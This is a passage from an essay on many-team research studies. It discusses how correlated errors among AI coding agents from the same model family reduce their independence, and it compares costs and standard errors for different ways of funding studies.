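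About two thirds of the agents used Claude models, and Maier notes that agents from the same model families had the same blind spots. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores also crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. This is a serious problem for a many-team study, which relies on independent teams.

Suppose the errors of any two teams have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* teams is then only as precise as the average of

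*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

fully independent teams. If ρ is 0.2, 936 agents are worth about five independent teams. Ten human teams with a correlation of 0.05 are worth about seven. These correlations are only illustrative, but at any fixed ρ the value can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents the organizers add.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), coding agents explored about three times as many specifications as human researchers, and their estimates were mostly close to the human ones. But on three outcomes, Claude Code's estimates were significantly more tightly clustered than the human teams'. An organizer who used only those agents would underestimate how much the answer depends on the analyst.

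Researchers can try to make agents more varied. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different personas, such as a supporter or an opponent of immigration, and ran 20 agents per persona on each of four scientific questions. A persona changes an agent's instructions but not what the underlying model has learned, and researchers still have to think of the personas. Another experiment, MoltJournal, draws its AI reviewers from different model families where possible. This is probably a better safeguard, though models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

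Organizers could measure how independent two agents are by planting errors in a set of studies and counting how often both agents miss the same ones. If each agent misses 30% of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 9% of them. If both miss the same 25%, the second agent catches few of the errors the first one misses. Until organizers have such measurements, they should count all agents built on one model family as a single team.

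For now, agents are more useful for assisting human teams than for replacing them. They can check data files, compare the code with the registered plan and keep track of changes, which are some of the tasks managers find hardest. People should still choose most designs. There is also a conflict of interest if agents built on Claude design and score a test that compares Claude with its competitors.

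### Spending the money on more single-team studies

Critics can reasonably ask whether funders should pay for additional ordinary studies instead. Small teams work faster, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Being a Team Player* cites research suggesting that they also tend to introduce new ideas, while large teams develop existing ones. AI behavioral science is a young field, and a large project that fixes its measures too early could spend years on a poor question.

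The cost of adding sites strengthens this argument. Suppose each site costs $5,000 for ethics approval, translation and training, and each participant costs $20. Suppose also that the standard deviation of true effects is 0.23 between designs and 0.06 between populations, the medians that Holzmeister and colleagues found. The standard error below is for the average effect across designs and populations, as in the earlier calculations.

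| Use of the money | People | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design at 20 sites | 4,000 | $180,000 | 0.23 |
| Two single-team studies with different designs | 8,000 | $170,000 | 0.17 |
| Ten teams, each with its own design and site | 6,500 | $180,000 | 0.08 |

Two ordinary studies with different designs are more informative than one design run at 20 sites, and they cost slightly less. Ten designs are better still. The prices are invented, but the ranking would stay the same even if they changed a lot.

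Coordination is worthwhile mainly because it prevents teams from measuring different outcomes, using different models or leaving disappointing results unpublished. Ten unconnected studies could be as precise as the ten coordinated ones, but if their teams did any of these things, nobody could combine the results without bias.

A funder could support a many-team study without 20 committees or a 400-author paper. It could give ten teams separate grants on the condition that they test the same question on the same model versions, include one common outcome, register their plans and post their data by a fixed date. Each team would design its own experiment and publish its own paper, so its members would receive ordinary credit. A small central group would preregister the pooled analysis and publish it whatever the results. The experiments would be less standardized and someone would still have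 to enforce the deadlines, but no team would have to wait for the other nine to finish writing.
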